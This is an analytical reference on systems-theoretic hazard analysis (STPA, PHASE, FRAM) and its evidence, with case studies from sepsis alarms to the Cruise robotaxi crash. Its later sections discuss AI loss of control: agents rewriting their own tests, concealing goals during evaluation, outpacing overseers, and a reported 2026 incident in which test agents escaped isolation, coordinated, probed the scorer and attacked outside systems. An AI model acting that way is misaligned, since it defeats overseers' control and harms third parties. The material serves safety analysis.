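| The guided questions will help me write an action plan | Most strongly agreed |
| It is feasible to write such a plan as part of the assessment | Most strongly agreed |

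The practitioners recognised the problem. They were confident in their assessments because they felt they had done their best with what they knew, but they accepted that they could have blind spots. One recurring blind spot was the assumption that people will do what the designers intend.

Their main worry was the size and complexity of the catalogue. Most thought analysts would not have time to consider the whole list, and they wanted to know when they could stop searching. Some thought many of the prompts would not apply to their field. Safety engineers in Singapore raised several of these concerns again when Leong presented the work to them, and they worried about using it across a large organisation. The more experienced interviewees and those from the air force were less convinced that the catalogue was worth the effort. With seven people, this difference could easily be due to chance,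 but Leong suggests that senior analysts may have been more doubtful because they had seen many earlier initiatives fail.

These ratings are evidence that practitioners found the approach sensible, but weak evidence that it works, because the interviewees were predicting what it would do for them and had not tried it on their own projects. Leong lists the wish to please the interviewer as a possible bias. He may have been interviewing colleagues, since he refers to "our Army and Navy counterparts", and that may have made this bias more likely.

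For an engineering test, the air force later cut the catalogue to 17 factors, each with one or two questions, such as who could change the test plan. This made it practical, but the people choosing the factors were the same kind of experts whose blind spots the full catalogue was supposed to cover. Leong recognises that trimming the list limits what it can prompt people to consider. The team planned to review its choices after three months and to follow the approach on one system for at least six months, but the thesis ends before any results.

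### STPA against fault trees and FMEA

A controlled experiment can avoid some of the problems in Leong's trials, because the participants need not be the people who developed the method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, at the University of Stuttgart, recruited 21 students and randomly divided them into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, fault trees and FMEA once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The groups had two hours of training in each method and up to two hours to apply it, and then agreed on a list of software safety requirements. For the train doors, one requirement might be that the software never opens them while the train is moving.

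Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured each method's "recall" (its share of all the requirements) and "coverage" (its share of all the types of requirement, such as missing input and wrong output).

| Method | Mean recall | Mean coverage | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 minutes |

STPA did best on both measures. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report statistically significant differences in effectiveness, and they conclude that STPA seems effective for this purpose but takes novices longer.

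The recall figures add up to exactly 1, which would happen if the researchers had combined the three lists without removing duplicates. It would also happen if no two methods produced the same requirement, but that seems unlikely for something as simple as a train door. Recall normally means the share of the correct answers that a method finds, but here it seems to mean the share of all the requirements the students wrote down. A group that padded its list with useless requirements would have raised its own score and lowered the others'. So the experiment supports the claim that STPA produces more requirements, but it does not show that they were the right ones.

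Coverage is a better measure because repeating a type of requirement does not increase it. However, the researchers based their types partly on Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA, the method she developed. Even so, STPA missed 30% of the types on average, if the total includes only types that at least one method addressed, as the definition suggests.

Some of STPA's advantage may also come from the extra time. If we divide recall by time, STPA's lead over FMEA falls from 36% to about 10%, although STPA is still about 45% ahead of fault trees. This adjustment is rough, because the last requirements on a list probably take longer to find than the first. The STPA groups used nearly all of the two hours allowed, so they might have found more without the limit.

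The students worked in groups, so the results for recall and coverage come from only nine lists, three for each method. Most of the students had little experience of safety analysis, and few had years of practice with the older methods. This makes the comparison fairer in one way, but it is weak evidence of what experienced engineers would find. The students rated the tables and notation of fault trees and FMEA as easier to understand (median 5 out of 5) than those of STPA (median 4). That could matter in practice, since the rest of an STPA depends on the diagram.

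### Comparisons by STPA's developers

Leveson and Thomas make a stronger claim in the *STPA Handbook*, that in all the comparisons with older methods, STPA found every causal scenario the other methods found and many more. They report that in some of these comparisons, the analysts had not been told about an accident that had already happened, and only STPA found its cause. They also say that STPA took much less time and money.

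Some comparisons concealed a real accident from the analysts, which Leong's railway trial did not do. The analysts could not steer towards the cause of an accident they did not know about, and the organisers could check the analysts' lists against what had happened. This design gives the best kind of evidence that STPA can find causes in advance.

To judge such a result, a reader also needs to know how long each list was. Suppose a system has 1,000 plausible scenarios, one of which later causes an accident. A team that picked 300 of them at random would have a 30% chance of including the right one, while a team that picked 100 would have a 10% chance. The first team would seem more perceptive, although neither had any insight. Before the accident, it would also have had three times as many scenarios to deal with and no way to tell which one mattered.

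The Stuttgart results do not fit the rest of the claim very well. The students' STPAs missed some types of requirement that the other methods found, and took about a third longer than the fault trees. The comparisons in the *Handbook* may have involved experts working on larger systems, where STPA could save more time, so both accounts could be correct. But one exception among beginners is enough to make "all" doubtful as a general rule.

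Thomas likewise reports that every trial of his formal procedure found something new. Eleven of the 14 entries on his list of trials name him or MIT, where he works. The other three are a US Army evaluation of STPA for aircraft safety assessment, work by Qualcomm on driver-assistance systems, and a collaboration with three people at Google.

A perfect record is less impressive when one new scenario counts as success, since a second look at a complex system will usually find at least one. The number of new scenarios that engineers confirmed, and the number they investigated and dismissed, would be more informative. A company like Google is well placed to provide these figures, because its engineers can often reproduce a suspected software fault in a test and check it against records of past outages.

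### Whether two teams would find the same causes

If the results depend heavily on who does the analysis, a successful trial by one team is weak evidence of what the next team will find. Thomas claims that his procedure gives more consistent results. Researchers could test this by having two teams analyse the same system separately and comparing their lists of causes. The two sepsis teams in the capture-recapture example would agree on 40% of the causes (20 of 50).

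Because the procedure uses templates, two teams that start with the same unsafe control actions will write nearly the same broad scenarios, whatever they know about the system. Agreement on those scenarios shows only that both teams followed the procedure. Agreement on the detailed causes would be much more informative, because finding them requires knowledge of the system, such as the fact that sensors slip during feeds.

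The Stuttgart experiment cannot measure agreement between groups, because only one group applied each method to each system. Of the four causes that Leong added to the brake analyses, only the overloaded pilot resembles anything from the 2017 trial on the same aircraft, which found pilot distraction, a wet runway and untrained ground crews. This suggests that what an analyst finds with the catalogue depends a lot on the analysis he starts from. It is not a fair test of consistency, because Leong started from different analyses of the aircraft and did not try to list every cause. Leong also says that the assessment may not be reproducible, because it depends on who is present and how experienced they are.

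High agreement would not prove that the causes were right either, because two teams of software engineers could produce identical lists that omit causes involving the nurse.

The sepsis developers could run a small test that avoids most of these problems. Two teams with similar backgrounds would each spend a day on an ordinary STPA. On the second day, one team would use the catalogue while the other continued without it. Someone outside both teams would then remove the teams' names from the new entries and shuffle them, and clinicians and engineers would check each entry.

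Suppose the team with the catalogue adds 12 causes, the other team adds five, and three from each list turn out to be real. The catalogue would not have helped its team find more real causes, and the developers would have had nine false leads to check instead of two. If six of the 12 were real, the catalogue would look much more worthwhile.

The developers could also keep a dated copy of both lists while the system runs in shadow mode. After a year, they could investigate each infection the system missed and check whether either team had listed the cause. Neither team could have used hindsight, because both wrote their lists before the misses happened.

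## What changes when the system contains a machine-learning model

When the Mars lander cut its engines too early, investigators could compare the software with its requirements and find what was missing. A machine-learning model contains much less that investigators can read, because its developers adjust a large set of numbers until the outputs fit the training data, rather than writing the rules it follows. The resulting model may work well without anyone being able to say how.

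When a system contains a machine-learning model, analysts lack several kinds of causal knowledge. They may not know why the model gives a particular output, what it can do, how varied its outputs can be, or how people will change their behaviour after using it for a while.

### Where the gaps appear in an STPA

Not knowing why a model gives an output mainly makes it harder to work out loss scenarios. An analyst can write "the dosing algorithm sets too large a dose while the patient's glucose is low" without understanding the algorithm. The analyst must then explain why it would do that, and for an opaque model the answer is often something like "poor training", which could explain almost any error and so leaves nothing specific to check. The sepsis model is easier to explain if it is a logistic regression, because it then gives each input a fixed weight and the developers can calculate how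 much each one contributed to a missed alarm.

Uncertainty about what a model can do affects the control structure first. If nobody knows that the model can take an action, the diagram will omit it and STPA's prompts will not cover it. Suppose a company's diagram shows a coding assistant with a single arrow to the codebase. If the assistant can also rewrite the tests that check its code, the diagram needs another arrow. Rismani and colleagues warn that some generative systems develop capabilities that amount to new control actions. A team can also overestimate a model. The diagram may then be correct, but the loss scenarios will omit the possibility that somebody relies on the model for a task it cannot do.

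The range of a model's outputs makes unsafe control actions hard to list. An insulin dose can be too large, too small, too early or too late, so a few entries cover most of the possibilities. An image generator can produce a picture of almost anything, and whether the picture does harm depends on who sees it and what they think it shows. STPA's four categories still apply, but nearly all the difficulty is in the category of providing an action when it is unsafe.

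As people adapt to a model, loss scenarios become harder to see at first, and the control structure can later become wrong. After a year of mostly correct alarms from the sepsis system, a busy physician on the ward might order a blood culture whenever the alarm sounds and at no other time. The system would then in effect be making the decision, even though the rules had not changed and the official diagram still showed its output as advice.

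Pilots are opaque, as machine-learning models are, and STPA has always had to deal with them. But engineers have decades of experience with what pilots can do and how they go wrong. They have less experience with machine-learning models, whose abilities can change suddenly with a software update.

### Three kinds of model

Rismani and colleagues chose their three case studies partly to find out whether different kinds of model require different work from the analyst. The sepsis system uses a simple statistical model, and a physician makes the decision. The insulin system, still in development, would set doses for an artificial pancreas, a device that measures a patient's glucose and pumps insulin automatically. The system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to choose those that earn a high score, called a reward. In the third case, artists use text-to-image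 models to make storyboards, the sketches that plan a film or video.

They divided each system into three parts and carried out a separate STPA of each part, which gave nine analyses in all.

| | Sepsis warning | Insulin dosing | Storyboarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the person | Physician makes the final decision | Patient does not decide on doses | Artist uses the model as a tool |
| Main sources | Meeting with the developers, published paper | Regular meetings with two reinforcement-learning researchers | Eight interviews, workshop with 15 participants |
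| Parts analysed | Data collection, model development, ward use | Pump in operation, model design, patient care | Training data, product integration, artist's use |
| Example of a hazard | The training data are mislabelled | The pump gives a larger dose than the patient needs | The product generates an unsafe image |
| Unsafe control actions | 9, 12 and 12 | 17 for the pump, no totals for the other parts | 22, 16 and 9 |

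The paper describes the meetings for the insulin system as monthly for eight months, but its supplement lists them as fortnightly from February to August 2023.

In the insulin case, it was clear where control lay. During operation, the learning agent sets the amount and time of each dose, the pump delivers it, and a glucose monitor reports back. The patient cannot send feedback directly to the pump or the agent. Most of the problems were therefore functional, such as a faulty monitor or a pump whose behaviour did not match the agent's commands. The analysts also traced causes back to the design stage, where a poorly chosen reward could favour a quick drop in glucose over the patient's long-term health. But one of the seven loss scenarios for the pump is only "improper design and training" of the algorithm, which shows how opacity can keep analysts from tracing causes further.

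Storyboarding made it much harder to decide where the system ended. Rismani and colleagues narrowed the boundary to making and publishing a particular storyboard, because "use of the demo" would have been too vague when people can use an image generator for almost anything. Within the narrower boundary, people have some control over harm through the prompts they enter, the filters that screen images, and the decision to publish.

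They also looked at what happens before the model reaches an artist, where many of the causes they found involved coordination between the team responsible for safety requirements and the product team. In one scenario, the safety team has too many reviews to finish and delivers its requirements late, so the product team processes the training data with outdated filters. Elsewhere in the analysis, the product team receives no feedback from the classifier that screens finished images. The analysts could find these problems without detailed information about the image model. This is a sensible way to work around the model's opacity, though it cannot explain why the model would turn an innocent prompt into a harmful picture.

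The counts in the table are a poor guide to danger. The analysts found nine unsafe control actions among the three control actions they examined in the artist's use of the model, and 22 among the four in the processing of training data. Yet the artist's use of the model has the most varied outputs of any part, and a single entry about a misleading image can cover thousands of different images.

It is also hard to separate the effect of the type of model on the findings from the effect of who took part. The analysis of the insulin pump found no unsafe control actions directly related to social or ethical risks, and the experts consulted were reinforcement-learning researchers. Yet according to the same case study, clinical trials often exclude minorities and people with other illnesses, and patients need sufficient means to use an artificial pancreas. A workshop with 15 patients might have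 produced a different list of unsafe control actions.

### The PHASE guideline

Rismani and colleagues used these cases to develop Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), a guideline that keeps the four steps of STPA and adds advice about AI to each.

In the first step, analysts look for death and injury, performance-related losses such as damage to a company's reputation, and sociotechnical losses such as loss of privacy or creativity. They draw boundaries around processes such as collecting data or using the product, because developers have more control over these than over what a model learns. In the second step, they may treat the same component as a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another. Datasets and safety filters can appear in the diagram alongside people.

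The third step needed the least change. In it, PHASE has analysts look for malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of coordination. In the fourth step, analysts also consider what happens if retraining, an update or a new use changes what the system can do before the safeguards are updated. Rismani and colleagues call this class of loss scenario unique to AI, which seems too strong, because Leveson has long argued that controls weaken over time and that people's process models go out of date. The newer difficulty is that retraining can change a component's behaviour in ways nobody specified.

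PHASE suggests useful practical limits of no more than ten losses, two to six hazards to begin with, and four or five control actions in the first diagram. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each part of the storyboarding case, which many teams could manage.

The guideline addresses some of the gaps better than others. Its flexible control structures help analysts consider how physicians might come to depend on an alarm, and its questions about updates cover changing capabilities. But it offers no comparable way to find out why an opaque model behaves as it does. Like ordinary STPA, it also has no set place to record the evidence for a loss scenario, so a team would still need to keep a separate record of which scenarios are untested.

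Rismani and colleagues tried the guideline with graduate students and in workshops, and used the feedback to improve it. They did not compare it with ordinary STPA, so we do not know whether it helps analysts find more real causes. They recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists, since one person led all the original analyses.

### Prompts for loss of control

None of the PHASE cases includes an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision. With agents, people could lose the ability to direct or stop a system they are responsible for. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a table of prompts to help analysts find causes of such a loss. The table covers a simple arrangement in which a human controls a process that contains an AI.

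The prompts cover the control loop one component at a time. Several of the most useful concern the human's process model. The person may misunderstand the AI's goals, overestimate or underestimate its capabilities, or not notice that conditions have changed since the AI was trained. For example, a team could install a much more capable model but keep the safeguards that suited last year's.

Other prompts apply even when the person understands the situation. An organisation may know that it should switch a system off but depend on it too heavily to do so. It may also relax its rules after a period without accidents because it takes that as proof that the rules were unnecessary. Both scenarios can occur even if the AI has no harmful goals.

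The study also lists "inscrutability" as a problem for sensing, the part of the loop that gives the controller information about what is happening, so opacity affects more than loss scenarios. A diagram may correctly show feedback from an agent to its operator, but that feedback may describe only what the agent did, and the operator needs to know what the agent is trying to do.

The table works rather like the HOT-PIE catalogue, but for one kind of AI problem. Analysts can use it to look for the causes of an effect, and people who write rules for AI can use it to look for the effects of a characteristic such as agency. But the table presents an operator's overconfidence in a weak system in the same form as an AI that conceals its goals during testing, although investigating them would require very different evidence.

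Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor chats for bomb threats. They found it straightforward to use, and many of its rows applied. This shows that the table's developers can use it, but they did not compare their results with those of analysts who lacked it. They do not claim that the table is complete or better than other approaches, and they leave open whether it could apply to AI far more capable than people. They exclude interactions between several AIs, the development stage, and systems in which an AI assists a human controller. The last exclusion would rule out much of the sepsis case, where the AI advises the physician. They also report that Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an AI system and found that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

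### A coding agent inside the company that built it

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) examines a more specific case, an AI agent that writes code for its own developer. It counts control as lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or stop an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The paper models a generic developer, based on public documents, and does not claim that any real company has exactly the controls it describes.

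Carlucci and colleagues first considered estimating the risk of loss of control numerically, as analysts can for some cyberattacks by dividing an attack into steps and giving each a probability. They concluded that this would not work because there is no established way to divide the path to loss of control into measurable steps, no catastrophic cases have occurred from which to calculate a rate, and tests of how models tend to behave are too immature to supply the missing numbers.

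This is a good reason not to give a single probability of catastrophe, but companies have some relevant data. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI reported passing on about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts for investigation over five months. Nobody knows what share of such alerts could lead to catastrophe, so the total cannot replace that probability. A company could still measure how long its alerts wait for review, and Carlucci and colleagues recommend collecting figures of this kind.

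#### What the public documents leave out

One of Carlucci and colleagues' three methods, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is for systems that exist mainly as a plan. Its usual input is a document that explains who will control what, with what feedback. AI companies do not publish such a document, so the team wrote one based on company safety frameworks, risk reports and current law.

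They then made two passes. In the first, they built a control structure from this material and labelled each element as stated, implied or absent. They assumed the company followed universal industry practices, but otherwise marked missing elements as absent rather than guessing. They also worked out what else would have to be true for the published plan to make sense.

In the second pass, they compared those requirements with other evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts. They marked a requirement "evidenced" if the evidence supported it, "violated" if the evidence contradicted it, and "unknown" if there was too little evidence to tell. Each unknown became something for companies to disclose.

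This is closer to Leong's uncertainty record than anything in PHASE is, because a reader can see which claims nobody has verified. However, the verdicts apply to requirements, not suspected causes. "Unknown" also means unknown to outsiders, and a company employee might be able to answer the question quickly.

The first pass produced about 50 findings about completeness and consistency, from a model with 21 control relationships. Three patterns stood out:

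- Some important actions have no named controller. The documents do not say who maintains the policy on what the AI can access, who assesses catastrophic risk, who can pause or restrict the AI if confidence in it falls, or who reports incidents to the regulator.
- The documents describe the mechanisms that enforce rules, such as access controls and restricted environments for running code, but not who writes and updates the rules. Reviewers check individual changes to the code, so nobody may notice that the rules as a whole have become too loose.
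- An executive can authorise temporary use of a model before a full audit, but the documents name nobody with the matching power to reduce its use.

The last pattern is less clear than the other two, because Carlucci and colleagues' own table gives the executive safety officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The missing power may be the narrower one of withdrawing a model quickly after people have started using it.

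They accept that a company may have filled these gaps privately. But when the law requires the company to carry out the task, a gap in the published record still matters because outsiders cannot check who is doing it. They describe the three possible verdicts for the second pass but do not report how many requirements received each.

#### What STPA and FRAM added

The STPA reduced the company to three controllers: a safety team, a software engineer and the AI agent. It identified eight hazards and 22 unsafe control actions. In one of these actions, the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful. The team may have seen the danger but had to wait for approval, or the alert may have arrived late. The published material describes a delay of about 30 minutes before a person reviews a flagged session. At a hypothetical rate of one action every ten seconds, an agent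 could take 180 actions in that time.

Their table links this late stop to three hazards, but not to the hazard of an AI working faster than its overseers can respond, which seems the closest match. The omission may be an oversight, but a reader cannot be sure, as with the TRUE and FALSE grid for the sepsis system.

Analysis using FRAM, which examines ordinary variation in everyday work, found four further patterns. Over months, staff may grant more exceptions and remove alerts that seem unhelpful, so that several safeguards weaken together. A new model may arrive before anyone has adjusted the monitoring for it. Reviewers may gradually come to judge the agent's work against code and tests it wrote earlier. They may also read the agent's explanation before its code, then look for confirmation of the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

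These patterns cover adaptation more fully than the STPA did, since they describe how people's habits change while every official control stays in place. But FRAM is meant for work that analysts have observed, and Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how work should happen. FRAM also normally assumes that technology varies little and that nobody is deliberately working against the controls. They had to set aside the first assumption for an AI agent. They dropped two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards and the other because it was about ordinary software quality.

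The analysts say that others using the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They have not confirmed that any of the hazards they list occurs in practice, and they do not rank them because ranking would require private data on incidents and workloads. Relying on public information hindered them less than they had expected, but it was enough only to produce a plausible list.

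They also say that testing the model alone would not have revealed these problems. That is almost certainly right, because such tests do not examine approval procedures or tired reviewers. But an experienced engineer might have found the same problems without the three methods, since the review delay, for example, was already in the published material.

### Language models as hazard analysts

Carlucci and colleagues also used language models for some of the analysis. For the STPA, a model drafted about 250 loss scenarios using Thomas's four classes. That is roughly 11 for each unsafe control action, compared with Rismani and colleagues' rule of thumb of two to five. The researchers verified the drafts but found them too detailed to work with, so a separate instance of the model grouped them into about 30 general types, although the published table has 35. Language models also helped interpret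 documents for STECA and suggest connections and patterns for FRAM.

Such a long list can be useful because writing scenarios is tedious and people tire of it, but most of the effort goes into checking them. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 250 drafts would need about 42 hours, several times as long as Rismani and colleagues spent on a whole part of the storyboarding case.

Grouping the drafts saves the reader time but can remove useful detail. For example, the published table links the unsafe control action of writing code with security flaws to only one of the 35 types, excessive trust based on past performance. Flawed examples in the agent's training data would be another obvious cause. The table lists at most four unsafe control actions per type, so it may give only examples, but a reader cannot recover the missing scenarios from it.

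The researchers reviewed the models' output and warn that this kind of help can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage. They do not report how many drafts they rejected or corrected, so there is no error rate. Researchers could estimate one with a blind check like the one suggested for the two sepsis teams, shuffling a model's scenarios among scenarios written by people. They would also need to count the real causes missing from the model's list, which is harder.

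A language model could probably suggest that a sensor on the ward might come loose. Rismani and colleagues' insulin case already includes sensor detachment among its scenarios. But the model would have no information that this happens during feeds on this ward unless somebody had written it down. It is therefore better suited to the catalogue's role than the nurse's, and its suggestions belong in the uncertainty record until somebody checks them.

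Analyzing a language model raises a further problem, because the model could be used to help analyze itself. One of Carlucci and colleagues' eight hazards is that the system being evaluated influences the criteria or tools used to evaluate it. A company would create that hazard if it asked its coding agent to draft the agent's own hazard analysis. Using a different developer's model would reduce the problem, but the two models might still miss the same hazards if they had learned from much of the same text.

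## Whether hazards of AI systems can be anticipated before release

A developer who analyses hazards before release hopes to prevent harm that would otherwise reach the public. For an AI system, that hope rests on five premises:

1. People can describe the harmful interactions before release.
2. The control structure that analysts draw matches the way people actually use the system.
3. The prompts lead analysts to the causes that matter.
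4. The team records uncertain causes and resolves them in time.
5. Someone with the authority to change or stop the system acts on the findings.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five premises holds for 80% of a system's hazards, independently of the others. The analysis would then prevent only about a third of the hazards, since 0.8<sup>5</sup> is 0.33. The premises are probably not independent, because a company that keeps careful records is also more likely to act on them, and a broad safeguard can work even when nobody has thought of the cause. But a team could do fairly well at every stage and still let many hazards through.

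### What a team could anticipate

People who argue about whether a hazard was foreseeable may mean its type, the causal path to it, or when and how often it would do harm. On the neonatal ward, one type is a late diagnosis because no alarm sounded, and one path to it is a sensor that slips off during a feed and hides the infection. STPA is for finding types and paths, not for estimating frequencies such as the number of infections the system will miss next year.

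A team often needs to anticipate only the type of hazard, as with the proposed warning about unreliable oxygen readings. When somebody says after an accident that nobody could have predicted it, they may be right about how and when it happened, but the team may not have needed to predict either.

Even the type of harm can be hard to describe if people disagree about what counts as harm. Rismani and colleagues point out that engineers have mostly applied STPA where everyone agrees on this, as they do that an aircraft that could crash is unsafe. Harms from AI are more contested and depend more on context. A team analysing an image generator has to decide whether a demeaning but legal picture is a loss before it can look for causes, and two reasonable teams may decide differently. It is therefore much more reasonable to assume that people can describe the harm in advance for a robotaxi than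 for an image generator used for storyboarding.

### The case for analysing first

People who rely on monitoring learn about a hazard when it harms somebody or nearly does. If the harm is severe, the first incident may kill someone. An analyst can ask what would happen if a car moved with a person underneath it before this ever happens, and can ask for a safeguard without knowing how rare the event is.

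Developers are also poor judges of which events are too strange to worry about. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that their sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. He cites staff at the robotaxi company Cruise, who used the words "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" about anticipating a sequence of events that had just happened. An analyst who must ask the same questions about every control action has less opportunity to skip events that seem strange.

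Rismani and colleagues add that an analysis can link each harm to the people who can reduce it. A company can assign that responsibility more calmly before release than after an accident, when the same people may be defending themselves against legal claims.

### The case for releasing in stages

The philosopher David Collingridge made the best-known argument against relying on foresight in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new but cannot yet foresee its effects, and that by the time they can see the effects, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this, and wanted decisions that people could recognize as mistakes and reverse cheaply. A staged release applies the same idea. The developer gives a few people access to the system, watches what happens, and keeps the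 ability to withdraw it.

Delaying release can also lead to deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) modelled the effect of allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, compared with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Earlier introduction saved more lives in nearly all the futures modelled, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. The argument for early release is strong if somebody can show that the cars are 10% safer, but that is hard to show in advance, particularly for rare and severe accidents.

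Cruise released its software in stages. According to The Robot Report, human operators supervised the cars at first, which showed engineers how the technology performed on real roads. The later driverless service usually started with limited hours and a smaller area. Staged release can help engineers find common problems, including some that no analyst would have listed. They are less likely to learn what the software does after a serious crash, because a supervising driver would normally take over then.

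### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless robotaxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossed in front of one of these cars against the signal and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her, and she ended up in the robotaxi's path.

Cruise commissioned two investigations, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, and Koopman combined their timelines. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel, and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull out of traffic and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

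The software had classified the impact as a side collision, which Cruise said led the car to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car could have continued for up to 100 feet, but one wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg, and the software stopped the car because of the abnormal wheel movement, without ever identifying a trapped person.

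#### Whether STPA's prompts lead to the dragging

The published investigations do not include an STPA, so the reconstruction below is this reference's own, made with the outcome already known. An unsafe control action in the *Handbook*'s form might read:

- Source: the driving software
- Type: provides
- Control action: the pullover
- Context: while a person is under the vehicle
- Link to hazard: the vehicle moves while a person is trapped beneath it

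An analyst can identify an unsafe pullover only if the control structure includes the pullover, which belonged there because it was a deliberate part of the design. Cruise explained in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that its software would either pull over or stay put after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In STPA, the analyst asks when pulling over would be unsafe, and a person under the car is one of the more obvious answers. When Cruise met its federal regulator the morning after its car hit a pedestrian, someone remarked that moving was the last thing anyone would want to do with a pedestrian underneath. According to Luu's detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, those present disagree about who said it but recall that the other side agreed.

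An analyst can learn more from the prompts about wrong or missing feedback. The pedestrian was so close that the car's body largely hid her from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. A wide-angle camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them after the collision. An analyst who asked how the car would know that somebody was underneath could have found both weaknesses by checking what each sensor could detect.

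The prompts about decisions made with correct information also apply. The software had braked for an unidentified object because it might be a person, but moved again after hitting it. An analyst could have questioned a rule that allowed this without knowing anything about side impacts.

An analyst who considered timing could also have anticipated the hazard in the Cruise robotaxi pedestrian dragging. A diagram might show that remote assistance staff could stop the car, but they connected only after it had begun to pull over, and nobody can veto a decision in a twentieth of a second. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, lists waiting for remote confirmation as one way to have avoided the dragging entirely.

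An analyst is much less likely to have written down the whole sequence, in which a neighbouring car throws a pedestrian across a lane and the software misclassifies a frontal impact as a side impact. A rule against moving after a possible collision with a person would have protected the pedestrian without the analyst foreseeing that sequence.

A robotaxi that follows the rule and stays put can block traffic, and Cruise was already under pressure about this. The federal vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, had opened an inquiry in December 2022 into Cruise vehicles that braked too hard or became immobilised, and city officials had complained about cars obstructing emergency crews. An STPA would have listed both hazards without ranking them, so a team that foresaw the dragging might still have chosen the pullover. Koopman's preference for a brief wait seems right, since it would usually hold up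 traffic for only a short time.

#### What Cruise had already analysed

GM said in a safety report on its self-driving vehicle that its engineers used HAZOP, fault trees and design failure mode analysis. The engineers asked how the vehicle would stay safe if something broke, and how it would drive safely when everything was working. The second question was the relevant one for the crash, because Exponent identified no hardware or software failure.

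According to the recall report, the software already kept the car stationary after some collisions, so somebody had probably recognised that moving could be dangerous. Cruise may therefore have anticipated the type of hazard but relied on a safeguard that worked only when the software classified the collision correctly. If so, the loss scenarios were incomplete, and a better list of hazards would not have fixed that.

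The public record does not show whether Cruise's engineers considered a trapped pedestrian and accepted the risk, considered one and trusted the classifier, or never considered the possibility. Both investigations excluded safety engineering practices from their scope, and a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) describes the published technical analysis as heavily redacted. It is also unclear whether STPA would have done better than the HAZOP, since a HAZOP team could have asked much the same questions about pulling over.

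#### What the road could have taught them

After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing historical driving data and running simulations to find out how often the software might make the same mistake. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered software going back to October 2021, so if anyone had recorded this question as an open uncertainty at the start, Cruise would have had nearly two years before the crash to do the same analysis.

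Monitoring alone was unlikely to reveal the problem sooner. At the estimated rates, a fleet driving five million miles would have a 5% to 39% chance of at least one such collision. According to Luu's notes, the October crash was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed a separate investigation into how the cars behaved around pedestrians, lists five pedestrian collisions, three of them with injuries. The two counts may cover different periods or vehicles, but either way a regulator would have had very few injuries to learn from.

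#### The organisation on paper and in practice

Analysts who modelled Cruise's response to a crash from its official documents would have got it wrong. The company's playbook assigned responsibilities, but staff abandoned it as "too manually intensive". Remote assistance contractors in Arizona could see and hear the crash almost at once, but 20 minutes later the incident team in San Francisco rated it as a minor collision. The first known message within Cruise about the pedestrian being dragged came at 3:45 the next morning. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, although a bystander did.

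These failures came too late to cause the dragging, but they are good evidence that a control structure on paper may not match the one people use. An analyst could have discovered some of the failures by watching a crash exercise.

### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the incident in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported the same month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Separately, Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests that dated back to April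 (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

Two of the analyses discussed earlier predate these disclosures. Barrett and colleagues published their prompts for loss of control in December 2025, and Carlucci and colleagues published their study of a coding agent in June 2026. The comparison in the table is again this reference's own, and neither group has claimed that it predicted the incidents.

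| What happened | Closest earlier entry | Kind of match |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got past the limits of their test environment | Carlucci and colleagues: safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy | Same type, no specific path |
| Agents tried to learn how the scorer worked | Carlucci and colleagues: the system under evaluation influences the criteria or tools used to evaluate it | Related type |
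| Hundreds of agents acted together | Barrett and colleagues: systems with several agents remain to be addressed | Acknowledged gap |
| The victims were other organisations | Carlucci and colleagues: the main losses fall on the developer | Outside the boundary |

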